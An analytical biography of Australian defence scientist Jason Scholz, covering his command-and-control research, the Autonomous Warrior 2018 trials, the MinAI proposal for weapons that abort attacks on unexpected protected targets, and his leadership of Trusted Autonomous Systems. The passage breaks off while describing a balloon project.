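# Jason Scholz: his career in Australian defence science and his views on military autonomy

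## Education and defence research, to 2018

Jason Scholz is an Australian engineer who worked for his country's Department of Defence on telecommunications, decision-making and autonomous systems, which are machines that choose their own actions within goals and limits that people set. He later became chief scientist and then chief executive of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), the not-for-profit company that ran Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre. With the ethicist Jai Galliott, he argued that weapons should carry artificial intelligence (AI) that stops attacks on protected people and places.

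Before TAS, Scholz made his career in the department's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), called the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) until July 2015. The government formed it in 1974 from several older defence laboratories. Its staff of more than 2,000, mostly scientists, engineers and technicians, give technical support to the armed forces and their suppliers. DSTG also represents Australia in The Technical Cooperation Program, through which the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share defence research.

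Scholz holds a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from the University of South Australia and a PhD in electrical engineering from the University of Adelaide, according to the biography in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018). The biography does not give the dates of his degrees, the subject of his thesis or the year he joined DSTO, and neither does *Jason Scholz*, his staff profile at RMIT University in Melbourne, where he later became a professor.

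The biography credits him with more than 75 refereed publications and patents in telecommunications, signal processing, AI and human decision-making. An electrical engineer, he had moved on to decision-making by 2003, when he and several colleagues were using board games to model military command. In one study they added a communications network to checkers and put a value on its links by making any piece cut off from the rest unable to move. In another they measured how material, tempo and depth of search affect the ratio of wins to losses in chess. Such games leave out almost everything about war, but researchers can replay them many times and change one thing at a time, which no military exercise allows.

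In June 2005 Scholz was working in DSTO's Command and Control Division. Command and control is how commanders give orders, allocate forces and follow events. By 2018 he was based in the Joint and Operations Analysis Division at Edinburgh, north of Adelaide. His published biographies do not list the posts he held in between or his rank in them.

### Ubiquitous command and control

Scholz's main theoretical work from his DSTO years is a scheme he developed with his colleague Dale Lambert, who had earlier built a software agent to manage the radar on an early-warning aircraft. The two were responding to "network centric warfare", an American doctrine of the late 1990s. According to the doctrine, connecting every sensor, weapon and headquarters would lead people to share information, and sharing it would let them see the same situation. They would then be able to coordinate themselves without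 waiting for orders, which would make missions go better. Australia adopted its own version of the doctrine in 2004.

In *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare* (2005), Lambert and Scholz supported the aim of network centric warfare but thought nearly every step meant to achieve it was flawed. They argued that if one tracking system reports a target and another, equally trusted, reports none, a shared database has to store one answer, and if that answer is wrong, everyone on the network receives it. Nor had anyone explained how units were supposed to coordinate without orders. The usual alternative, a hierarchy, is slow to revise a plan because each change has to pass through every layer. It is also fragile, because a hierarchy of N people has only N−1 links, so one break near the top isolates everyone below it. Its headquarters is an obvious target for bombing, and building a spare protects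 against the loss of only one.

Their answer was to put some capacity for command and control on every platform, whether a frigate, a fighter, a drone or even a missile. An enemy would then have to destroy all the platforms to destroy the command system, and each loss would weaken it only a little. Lambert had proposed this in a 1999 paper, under the name "ubiquitous command and control". Scholz joined him for the 2005 paper and a 2007 journal article. Scholz's slides from 2021 credit the scheme to both men for all three years, although Lambert wrote the 1999 paper alone.

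People and machines hold the same kinds of role in the scheme. Each can ask for or pass on information, and assign or accept tasks. A machine's competence determines which agreements it should enter, and those agreements determine its responsibilities. Any authority it has comes from its role in them, not from a fixed rank. Lambert and Scholz compared this with eBay, where anyone can buy or sell and users police each other largely through ratings. A unit can also go along with the agreed view of a situation while keeping its own contrary evidence, in case the majority is wrong.

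They thought experiments should determine how much to leave to people. People improvise brilliantly and also make terrible mistakes, and often the same people do both. They therefore argued that software should stay out of the way where human judgement is likely to do well, and assist or possibly override it where it is likely to fail. In their example, a missile sent to destroy a railway bridge just as a passenger train is crossing should hold off until the train has gone. Scholz and Galliott returned to this idea more than a decade later.

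All this depends on a set of rules for making agreements. Several such protocols already existed, beginning with the "contract net" of 1980, in which one program announces a task and others bid for it. Lambert and Scholz added a more elaborate one, the Legal Agreement Protocol, modelled on contract law. Suppose a coordinator on shore wants a bay searched for a missing kayaker before dark, and three drones are in range.

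1. The coordinator's software works out which drones might manage the job and sends each of them a request. The coordinator can retract it without penalty at any time before accepting an offer.
2. Drone A replies with a proposal to cover the bay in ninety minutes, and drone B with a proposal to do it in fifty. Drone C is low on battery and sends nothing. A proposal commits nobody, and the drone that sent it can withdraw it.
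3. The coordinator prefers B's proposal and invites B to make a formal offer. B's camera has just failed, so B declines. The coordinator invites A instead.
4. Drone A sends a formal offer. If the coordinator accepts before A revokes it, A has to do the search. The coordinator can wait in case something better turns up, at the risk that A revokes in the meantime.
5. The coordinator accepts, and the acceptance binds both sides. Whichever side then backs out is liable for damages.

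These steps don't require the coordinator to be a person. Halfway through the search, drone A could send its own request to the crew of a patrol boat to look at a shape in the water, which would put a machine in a command role towards people.

Damages make little sense for a drone, which owns nothing. A working version would presumably need a substitute, perhaps a record of broken agreements that counts against a machine when it next bids. Rank is a more serious difficulty. Lambert had written in 1999 that competitive advantage could override it, and he and Scholz expected to be accused of heresy for suggesting that forces might operate without a headquarters overseeing them. Armed forces have ranks partly because somebody has to answer for what a unit does. The 2005 paper allows for a rule that gives priority to requests from senior people, but a force that applied such a rule to everything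 would nearly be a hierarchy again.

The paper makes a useful distinction between safety requirements that are preferences, which the system can trade against each other, and critical requirements, which it must satisfy at all times and which call for formal proof. It is hard to prove anything about a group of machines whose membership and agreements keep changing. The paper sets out a design philosophy but does not test a working system.

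### Common control

The idea reappeared in a more practical form sixteen years later, in *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, Scholz's slides for a 2021 seminar. The slides included an Australian version of common control, which is software that lets one operator task unmanned vehicles from different makers through one interface. Makers tend to sell each vehicle with its own control station, so a navy that buys from five companies can end up with five sets of screens and five trained crews. Scholz presented the Australian version as an opportunity still to be taken up, and labelled it with the name of the earlier scheme.

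It has three main layers. The top layer is a common language in which commanders give tasks to machines and AI software suggests courses of action and can explain them. The middle layer is a protocol that uses "electronic legal agreements" to bind mission requests to bids in a marketplace, which is recognisably the procedure of 2005. The bottom layer consists of software bridges that connect to each maker's control station and use the vehicle's existing autonomy, so nobody needs to rebuild the vehicle. A further protocol manages the radio spectrum that all the vehicles have to share. In the kayaker's case, the coordinator would type or speak one request, the agreement layer would assign it to a drone, and a bridge would translate it into commands for that drone's control station.

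The stated purpose in the slides is to give a commander several ways to attack at the same time, so that an enemy has to counter all of them. The sample orders include engaging a fighter and distracting an air-defence system. In another, a person authorises immediate fire on a surface target.

In the 2005 version of the scheme, a goal could start with any person or machine in the network and spread if it won enough support. In May 2021, Scholz described to the defence writer Robbin Laird a process that starts with people. They state goals, machines reply with what they can do, the two sides form a contract, and the machines then subcontract to other machines "within the commander's intent". This later account is much easier to fit into an existing chain of command, but Laird (2021), in *The Eco-System for Next Generation Autonomous Systems and Shaping a Way Ahead*, did not ask whether Scholz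 had changed his mind or was only describing the scheme more tactfully to a military readership.

### Trusted autonomy

By 2018 Scholz was leading DSTG's strategic research initiative on trusted autonomous systems. It covered machines that can operate on their own for long periods, machine cognition, and the integration of people with machines. The initiative worked with foreign governments, universities and companies. His biography does not give its start date or budget.

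The same year he published a book on the subject, edited with Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales and Darryn Reid, a DSTG colleague. In their introduction Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, define autonomy as more than acting in an environment: the agent also has to survive what the environment does to it. They explain action with an idea from the work with Lambert, as the use of capability to achieve intent, given awareness. The 2005 paper has this as a small optimisation problem. At time *t*, the agent should pick the course of action that minimises

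Σₖ difference(Intentₜ,ₖ , Awarenessₖ)

where Intentₜ,ₖ is the state of affairs it wants at a future time *k*, and Awarenessₖ is what it expects to observe at that time. A drone that wants the whole bay searched by dusk, and can foresee only 60% of it searched, has a gap to close. It can fly faster or find help. If neither is possible, the intent has to give way, which is why the authors speak of "achievable intent".

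They are less definite about trust, and doubt that anyone will arrive at one precise definition. They also object to the usual method, in which researchers work out what trust means between people and then look for the parts that apply to machines. That method is enough if the only aim is to get people to accept a machine. But if both parties are autonomous, each has to trust itself and then the other, so the machine must also have some way of judging the human. They leave how it would do so as a research question. They treat a machine's ability to refuse a goal, for instance when it detects that the action would be illegal, as an important part of trust. This resembles the example of the missile at the railway bridge.

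Another contributor to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018), the philosopher Kate Devitt, divides trustworthiness into competence (skill, reliability, experience) and integrity (motives, honesty, character). She argues that the threshold for trust depends on who is trusting and what is at stake. She also suggests that trust is highest at human levels of competence and falls on either side, so a machine could lose trust by exceeding them. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu prove, under formal assumptions they admit are naïve, that an agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed, rational observer. The book's 21 chapters contain no agreed test for certifying a machine as trusted.

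Scholz's own chapter is narrower and more concrete. A classifier, here a program that sorts images into categories, normally learns by reducing its total number of errors, but some errors do more harm than others. Mistaking a truck for an ambulance may waste an opportunity, while mistaking an ambulance for a truck may kill the people inside. Scholz devised a training objective that lets the designer specify which confusions matter most, and the network then learns to shift its mistakes towards the less harmful ones. He tested it on handwritten digits from up to three databases, with a shallow network and a deep one, and found that he could control the distribution of errors, even on data unlike the training set. However, the total number of errors rose. Abbass and colleagues point out that an adversary with access to the training could also use the method to steer mistakes. Handwritten digits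 are also very different from images taken by a camera on a moving drone. Still, of all Scholz's work in these years, this chapter comes closest to a measured result on trust.

### Autonomous Warrior 2018

Scholz also chaired the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, a series of trials under The Technical Cooperation Program, and represented Australia in it. The challenge was meant to find out what autonomous systems could do for forces operating near a coast, get equipment from the program's five member countries working together, and try out teams of people and machines. The Australian Naval Institute's *2020 ANI McNeil Prize Awarded to Professor Jason Scholz* (2020), the citation for a naval prize he won later, credits him with guiding the Americans and the British as they developed their common control systems and demonstrated them side by side.

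The fifth and last trial in the series, nicknamed the "Wizard of Aus", was part of a larger event, Autonomous Warrior 2018, at the naval base HMAS Creswell on Jervis Bay. According to SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019), DSTG led the event from 5 to 23 November with support from the Royal Australian Navy. Companies showed their products in the first week, and the navy and army exercised unmanned vehicles they already owned. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* describes its reporter's tour of the base sports field with Scholz and his co-host, Commander Paul Hornsby, during which one robot drilled holes in the turf, then lifted an egg and put it back unbroken.

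The scientific trial at Jervis Bay focused on having one person control many unmanned vehicles through Allied Impact, a system built from all five countries' software. Unmanned vehicles of the time had little autonomy and generally needed several people each, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay*. In one scenario the forces chased and caught arms smugglers, and underwater vehicles then found the weapons thrown overboard and identified them down to the serial numbers.

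Scholz told Laird in 2021 that 45 companies took part with live demonstrations, and that a single operator at a workstation controlled 13 semi-autonomous vehicles at the same time, in the air, on the surface, underwater and on land. The Australian Department of Defence (2018) announced up to 500 people from more than 40 companies, which roughly matches his company count. However, Defence Connect's *Defence to highlight future of unmanned operations at Autonomous Warrior 18* put the number of participants due to give live demonstrations at 26, so Scholz may have been counting all participants.

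The discrepancy in the number of vehicles matters more. In *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, DSTG scientists Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) report that the single operator controlled 17 unmanned vehicles, of which only six were live. The other eleven were presumably simulated. The figure of thirteen may come from a different run or a different way of counting, but neither source explains the difference. The DSTG figure is safer to use because it comes from the people who ran the evaluation and separates real vehicles from the rest.

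The team joined 22 components from 14 organisations into one system. They ran six live trials, covering smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base, in which an experienced operator ran the system while seven military specialists watched and scored. In seven simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks, the specialists operated the system themselves. Operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a commander's question, and more than 95% of the answers were right. The workload was acceptable, though operators dropped some less valuable tasks. All seven specialists thought the system could speed up an operator's response to new events, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed.

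One trained person can supervise a mixed group of vehicles from different countries through one interface, at least for about an hour and with much of the group simulated. The published results do not compare that person's performance with that of separate crews, and the savings in time and staff are the opinions of seven specialists. Their trust in the system varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to its immaturity or to the specialists' limited understanding of it. The reported measures do not cover jamming or lost radio links, which any real opponent would try to cause.

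The trial included some ideas from ubiquitous command and control but was not a test of it. Allied Impact had a virtual presenter that briefed the operator and explained the software's recommendations, much like the television-news-style briefings Lambert and Scholz had wanted machines to give. But the DSTG results contain nothing about vehicles bidding for tasks or binding themselves by agreement, which was the part of the scheme that most needed a trial.

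## The argument for weapons that refuse protected targets

A group of 122 Australian researchers in AI and robotics wrote to Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull on 2 November 2017, asking him to make Australia the twentieth country to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In their letter, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), they objected to weapons that "remove meaningful human control" from the choice of targets and the use of lethal force. Hundreds of Canadian researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, released their own letter at the same time, according to UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017).

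Toby Walsh, an AI professor and one of the Australian signatories, gave his reasons in The Conversation's *Dear Prime Minister, we'd like you to join the call*. He worried less about smart AI than about "stupid AI", because armed forces would be giving machines life-or-death decisions they could not yet make correctly. As the machines improved, he expected them to destabilise relations between states and become another weapon of mass destruction.

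Galliott and Scholz replied in the winter of 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. They read the letter as calling for a complete ban on AI in weapons, and warned that such a ban could block technology that saves lives. They asked why a missile with an advanced seeker, its guidance sensor, could not recognise a red cross and abort the strike. They also reused the railway-bridge example from Lambert and Scholz's 2005 paper.

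The signatories asked for a narrower ban than their letter's title suggests, since the title sounds like a call to keep all AI out of weapons. If a person aims a missile and its software can only call off the attack, the person still chooses the target, so the ban would probably have allowed it. Galliott and Scholz were partly arguing against a position the signatories had not taken.

Galliott and Scholz returned to the idea in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), a chapter for an Oxford handbook. They define ethical AI as AI that yields humanitarian benefits, and offer fourteen guidelines for it.

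### How MinAI works

They call this kind of software MinAI, short for minimally-just AI. Suppose commanders want to destroy an ammunition store.

1. People choose the target through the normal targeting process, which includes checking for hospitals and other protected sites nearby. They give the weapon its target data, and it cannot pick a different target.
2. As the weapon approaches, its software scans the area that the explosion will affect. It looks for a short, fixed list of things: protective emblems, protected locations, signs of surrender such as a white flag or a radio beacon, and people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through wounds, capture or surrender.
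3. A truck marked with a red cross pulls up beside the store. Nobody had expected it, so the software overrides the order and carries out a failsafe that its designers specified in advance, perhaps steering the weapon into an empty field.
4. The weapon logs what happened, so that investigators can review it later.

The weapon refuses only when the protected target is unexpected. If the planners had known about the truck and judged the attack lawful anyway, the weapon would go ahead. People still make the legal judgements, so MinAI will not stop an attack if a commander wrongly decides that a hospital has lost its protection.

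The value of a weapon that refuses protected targets depends on how many attacks on protected people are mistakes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties that attributed the vast majority to human error. The attackers had missed signs of civilians or mistaken civilians for fighters. American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition struck several hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent.

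The hospital strikes are the best cases for MinAI, but it would do little to prevent attacks based on mistaken identity. A farmer whom a drone crew mistakes for a fighter wears no emblem and has no reason to surrender, so the 2018 version of MinAI would find nothing on its list and let the attack continue.

### MaxAI and the ethical governor

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, which would judge the full range of what is ethically permissible in an attack. In 2018 they regarded the "ethical governor", designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues, as the most advanced prototype. In that design, when a robot's tactical software proposes a lethal action, a second program called the constraint interpreter checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which the designers have written in formal logic.

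One of those laws is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A camera can't measure military advantage the way it can detect a red cross. MaxAI could also conclude that an attack was obligatory, even where its engineers had not foreseen the need. Galliott and Scholz list this as a benefit, but it is also the feature most likely to alarm Walsh.

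They prefer MinAI, the narrower system, mainly because it has less to interpret. Each further judgement gives the software another way to make a fatal mistake, especially when two rules conflict. A faulty MinAI can stop a lawful attack or fail to stop an unlawful one, but it can't start an attack. They also argue that MinAI keeps moral choices closer to the people who design and use the weapon. They therefore consider building MinAI a moral duty, and building MaxAI optional, though it might do good.

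Their remaining reason was doubt about the technology, which looks less justified now. They wrote that neural networks had "currently irresolvable problems" and could win at Go and poker but not match human reasoning in open settings such as roads and conflict zones. They called it speculation to expect general AI, which would match people across most tasks, within twenty to thirty years. They also doubted that powerful enough computers would fit into cheap, disposable weapons. Walsh had similar doubts about the technology but concluded that machines should not make life-or-death decisions, while Galliott and Scholz concluded that they should make only the easiest ones.

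Neural networks now write software and reason through long problems in ordinary language. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that armed forces have already built large language models into their work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The case for MinAI can therefore no longer depend on MaxAI being remote. The 2018 complaint that these systems' reasoning is hard to follow has lasted better, and Küsters and Conradie still count opacity among the things that undermine human oversight. The case for MinAI now has to depend on keeping judgement with people who can answer for it. That reason would still apply if machines became good at judging proportionality.

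### Article 36 and a shared standard

Galliott and Scholz wanted to bring MinAI into use through an existing legal duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A 1987 commentary extends the duty to existing weapons whose function a state alters. Adding MinAI to a missile already in service would therefore require a new review.

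Reviewers have traditionally examined a weapon's technical performance and assumed that people would decide when to use it. MinAI leaves one of those decisions to the weapon's software, so the review would have to test that decision too. That might mean measuring how often the software recognises an emblem through rain or at a steep angle.

Article 36 deliberately leaves the method of review to each state. Galliott and Scholz suggested an exception that would make the ability to recognise and avoid protected objects a recommended standard. They thought pursuing this might be in the interest of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They cited the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as a precedent. Its signatories agreed to reach a further understanding whenever science improved their armaments, to reconcile the necessities of war with the laws of humanity.

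Galliott and Scholz also proposed that states share the code and the training data, such as images of red crosses in realistic scenes. Poorer countries could then adopt MinAI cheaply, and arms companies that ignored it would face moral pressure. Researchers everywhere could attack the software to expose its weaknesses, but enemies could do the same. Galliott and Scholz expected openness to improve security on balance. This is a familiar argument for open software, but a thousand missiles in storage are harder to patch than phones.

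### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. People have planned and approved 1,000 attacks, 10 of which involve a protected object that nobody has noticed. The detector recognises 90% of protected objects and raises a false alarm in 2% of the attacks where there are none.

| | Weapon aborts | Attack goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen protected object (10 attacks) | 9 | 1 |
| No protected object (990 attacks) | about 20 | about 970 |

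MinAI prevents nine of the ten attacks on protected objects, but it also aborts about 20 lawful attacks. Roughly two of every three aborts are mistakes, even though the detector is fairly good, because lawful attacks outnumber attacks on protected objects by 99 to 1.

For a commander, the harm from a false alarm depends on the target. An ammunition store will probably still be there tomorrow, but a launcher about to fire at a town may not be, and people can die if a false alarm stops the attack on it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues more generally that restraint can itself be ethically harmful. On these figures, MinAI is worthwhile if sparing one protected object matters more than losing about 2.2 lawful attacks.

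Designers could reduce the false alarms by requiring the software to be more certain before it aborts an attack, but it would then recognise fewer hospitals. Scholz's earlier method for shifting a classifier's mistakes towards the less harmful ones would help to apply a chosen threshold, but somebody would still have to decide how many wrongly aborted attacks to accept in order to spare one hospital.

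An opponent of autonomous weapons can accept that averting nine attacks is a gain and still object to the other 970, because MinAI has not checked whether any of them was proportionate. Its success in recognising emblems also does not show that a machine should be allowed to choose targets.

The detector is most useful when people have missed something, and people often miss things because of darkness, dust or cloud, which can also obscure a camera's view. Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured emblem may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. A detector that finds 90% of emblems in clear daylight could find far fewer of the ones that crews overlook. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* (2024) therefore recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a particular task and user, rather than in general.

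Devitt and colleagues show frames from trials in which software picked out red crosses on tents, a white flag, and people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. They do not give error rates, so their trials don't provide real figures to replace the invented ones.

### False emblems and altered images

If weapons won't attack anything marked with a red cross, fighters have a reason to paint red crosses on tanks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this would be perfidy, which Article 37 of the protocol prohibits. But Article 37 covers only people who fake protection in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Painting an emblem on an ammunition store only to protect it falls under Article 38, which bans misusing emblems. Both are illegal, but Galliott and Scholz accept that many fighters ignore the law.

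Their practical answer is to check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. Once planners know an emblem is false, it is no longer unexpected, and the weapon can proceed with the attack. Devitt and colleagues add that good software would also recognise the outline of a tank beneath the red cross, and could look for an official beacon or for satellite evidence of troops nearby. These checks are sensible, but software that weighs a tank's outline against its emblem is deciding whether a claim to protection is genuine, which is the kind of interpretation MinAI was meant to avoid.

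Another approach is to make the emblem harder to fake. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) proposes a sign that machines can read across several frequencies, with encryption and a way to authenticate the signal. This sign could also help with the infrared problem. However, a field hospital would need working equipment to gain the extra protection, while the traditional sign requires only red paint.

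An enemy can also attack the weapon's sensors. Galliott and Scholz reply that a hospital would not do this, so if the target defends itself this way, the weapon no longer needs MinAI. This reply overlooks protected targets nearby. If a tank crew blinds the sensors to save itself, the weapon also cannot detect an ambulance parked beside the tank.

The most technical dispute concerns images altered to fool neural networks. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues marked stop signs with what looked like ordinary wear, and a network classified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. The same method could make the red cross on a hospital unrecognisable to a weapon, or give a tank an emblem that only machines can detect.

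Galliott and Scholz sided with Jiajun Lu and colleagues, who repeated the stop-sign test with a detector and found no errors. A detector has to find an object in a whole scene before the object can be labelled. Eykholt's team had tested only a classifier, which labels an image already cropped around the sign. Galliott and Scholz thought it hard to imagine markings that would defeat a detector at every angle, at every distance and in every light, though they called for more research.

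Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, lost its advantage in 2018, when other researchers printed altered stop signs that it consistently mistook for other objects. Devitt and colleagues later used the same detector to find red crosses on a mobile military hospital. They suggest protecting the training data from tampering and comparing the detector's results with other reports, such as a record that a hospital stands at that location. Those comparisons need a communications link or an up-to-date map, and a missile in flight may have neither.

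### Complacency and responsibility

People who trust a safety device may take less care. In their handbook chapter, Galliott and Scholz list "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the potential consequences of MinAI. On the invented figures, the benefit would disappear if careless planning raised the number of unseen protected objects from 10 to 100 in every 1,000 attacks. The detector would then miss 10 of them, as many as would be attacked with the original level of care and no detector. A little complacency would therefore not cancel the gain for hospitals, but any extra carelessness would increase the risk to civilians whom MinAI can't recognise, with no offsetting benefit to them.

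There is some reason to expect carelessness. Küsters and Conradie argue that people who supervise AI targeting often do so in name only, partly because of incentives and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. They are concerned with systems that help to produce attacks, whereas MinAI never recommends one, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. But a crew could still assume that MinAI has approved an attack because it has not intervened. The risk is probably greater with a tool that presents its findings to people before they decide, such as Athena AI. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI as an Australian program that identifies people and objects that forces may not target.

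Responsibility is harder to settle. *Humanity in war* (2024) describes how the law can go wrong with autonomous weapons, either by holding nobody accountable or by blaming a user for an outcome that he or she barely influenced. The handbook guidelines make commanders, developers and defence departments accountable for ethical weapons, and call for a record of every transfer of responsibility. A log would help investigators establish whether the software missed the emblem or a commander had dismissed it beforehand. They would still have to decide how to divide the blame between a developer who accepted a 10% miss rate and a commander who relied on the software.

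The 2018 article also warns that operators who leave difficult moral decisions to MaxAI may lose the ability to make them. The same could happen on a smaller scale to crews who leave the search for red crosses to MinAI.

The chapter also raises the possibility that combatants could be denied surrender technology. An army could presumably withhold surrender beacons from its own soldiers to stop them giving up. If weapons came to rely on beacons to recognise surrender, a soldier with only a white cloth would be worse off than before.

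### Does MinAI count against a ban?

MinAI is relevant to one argument for banning autonomous weapons, which is that they can't tell protected people from lawful targets. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer support a ban but think campaigners should put human dignity first rather than rely on this argument, because it implies that autonomous weapons become acceptable once they can tell the difference.

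Better detection does not answer every objection to autonomous weapons. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes them even if they follow the rules of combat better than people do, because humans have a valuable capacity to act beyond those rules. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, presents emotions as indispensable to moral reasoning and would limit AI to supplementing human decisions. MinAI comes close to meeting that condition, although a weapon that overrides an order does more than supplement a human decision.

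In a 2022 chapter, the philosopher Leveringhaus examines objections to autonomous weapons based on responsibility gaps, human dignity and human agency, and finds that some fail to distinguish these weapons from established ones. He still considers autonomous weapons problematic because they are unpredictable. MinAI would make a weapon less likely to hit a hospital without making its choice of targets easier to predict.

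A government could therefore ban weapons that select their own targets and require MinAI in all the others. The 2018 article makes a good case against banning all AI from weapons, but almost none for letting machines choose whom to attack. Campaigners have some reason to be wary of MinAI, since a manufacturer could add it to a weapon that chooses its own targets and advertise the weapon as humane.

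Governments have not adopted the ban that the 2017 signatories wanted, but they have continued to discuss it under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum named in the letter. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty to regulate autonomous weapons should include. Midway through the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported such a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

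The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. A country could put MinAI in its own weapons without waiting until 2028, because each state carries out its own Article 36 reviews.

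## Leading Trusted Autonomous Systems, and his career since

TAS opened in 2018, the year Galliott and Scholz published their article on MinAI. Christopher Pyne, then Minister for Defence Industry, had announced the centre on 6 July 2017. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *$50 million for industry and Defence to work together on trusted autonomous* (2017), the federal government would give the centre A$8 million a year, up to A$50 million over seven years.

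In an Australian Cooperative Research Centre, companies, universities and public laboratories do research together, and the government pays part of the cost. Australia has set up more than 215 of these centres since 1990. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program* explains that the defence version gives the department more say. Defence chooses the field before a centre exists, and all participants must work towards the centre's published goals. A company leads every project. A centre runs for five to seven years and can be extended once, by up to three years.

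Pyne named the founding members of TAS in the Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017): BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the manufacturer DefendTex and DSTG. Queensland won a competition to host the headquarters and matched the federal money with A$50 million in cash and in kind. The chair, Jim McDowell, came from the defence industry and planned the centre with a panel of experts that included Ian Chubb, a former Chief Scientist of Australia. Large companies led the first three projects: Thales at sea, BAE Systems on land and Lockheed Martin in the air. iTnews' *Defence gets its autonomous systems CRC* reported that industry's contributions could bring the centre's total value to more than A$121 million.

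The official grant record, GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), lists a grant of A$55 million for the period from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. This is probably the same A$50 million with 10% goods and services tax added. The formal launch followed on 23 May 2018 at a robotics conference in Brisbane, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2018). Scholz dates the company's start to the middle of that year.

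Scholz was chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems by late 2018 and its chief executive by July 2020. The public record does not give the exact date of either appointment. The businesswoman and academic Michele Allan became chair in April 2019 (Australian Department of Defence, *New Chair of Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, 2019).

### How the centre ran its projects

Each project had to start from a defence need, and its backers had to show how it could change the way the Australian Defence Force (ADF) fights. Scholz said that the centre chose among proposals with the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after a 1970s director of DARPA, the American defence research agency. The list covers what the researchers are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach, who cares if they succeed, what it will cost, and how they will know that it is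 working.

A company then led the work and subcontracted academics and government scientists, an approach Laird called novel. Researchers more often win the money themselves and look for an industrial user afterwards. Many defence inventions never get from a working prototype to a product that somebody buys, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". Scholz hoped that a company with its own money at stake would get its invention to market.

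The company generally owned the intellectual property. Defence got a royalty-free licence for research only, so it would normally have to buy the product to use it in the field. Taxpayers could therefore pay for much of the development and then pay again for the result. That is reasonable if the prototype would otherwise go unused, but it means the centre's success depends heavily on whether anyone bought what it produced.

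In April 2021 Scholz told a seminar that TAS had set up 14 projects and two "common-good" activities, one on ethics and law and the other on assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough to approve. He put total commitments at more than A$250 million but did not break the total down or say how much of it was cash. The federal and Queensland governments contributed about A$100 million, so at least A$150 million must have come from elsewhere, presumably from companies, universities and the armed services. This is plausible because, according to a promotional profile in Defence Connect, TAS had delivered 23 projects by 2024, and the federal fund behind the original A$50 million had paid for only six of them.

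The 14 projects included two stages of the same work on high-altitude balloons, and Scholz listed only one project as complete. That project, Cognitive ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), aimed to let people give a team of aircraft a task instead of steering them. The aircraft would use onboard software to look for targets, and would adapt if a task failed or a threat appeared. The project team built a digital twin, a software copy of the system, and used artificial scenes to train the image recognition. They then tested the software with real components attached, and later demonstrated the whole system outdoors. Scholz still wanted the training to be faster, because it took too long for real operations.

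Australian Defence Magazine reported that more than 200 delegates attended TAS's symposium in Townsville two weeks later and heard about two completed projects. One was Athena AI, which detects protected objects, and the other was a Boeing project, probably Cognitive ISR.

Scholz also reported a "successful external review" by a team under Ian Chubb, but did not give its findings. Chubb had sat on the panel that shaped the centre in 2017, so he was partly judging his own advice, though he was eminent and had no need to flatter anyone. His review came well before the outside evaluation that the program's rules required in the second-to-last year of funding, which for TAS would have been 2022–23.

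### From balloons to an airship

The balloon project, which TAS and its partners began in 2020 under the name FireFly, drifted far from its original idea. The first stage was for the emergency services, with balloons that would detect bushfires, measure how much there was to burn, and relay communications. A second stage would give the armed forces surveillance, communications and a backup for satellite navigation.

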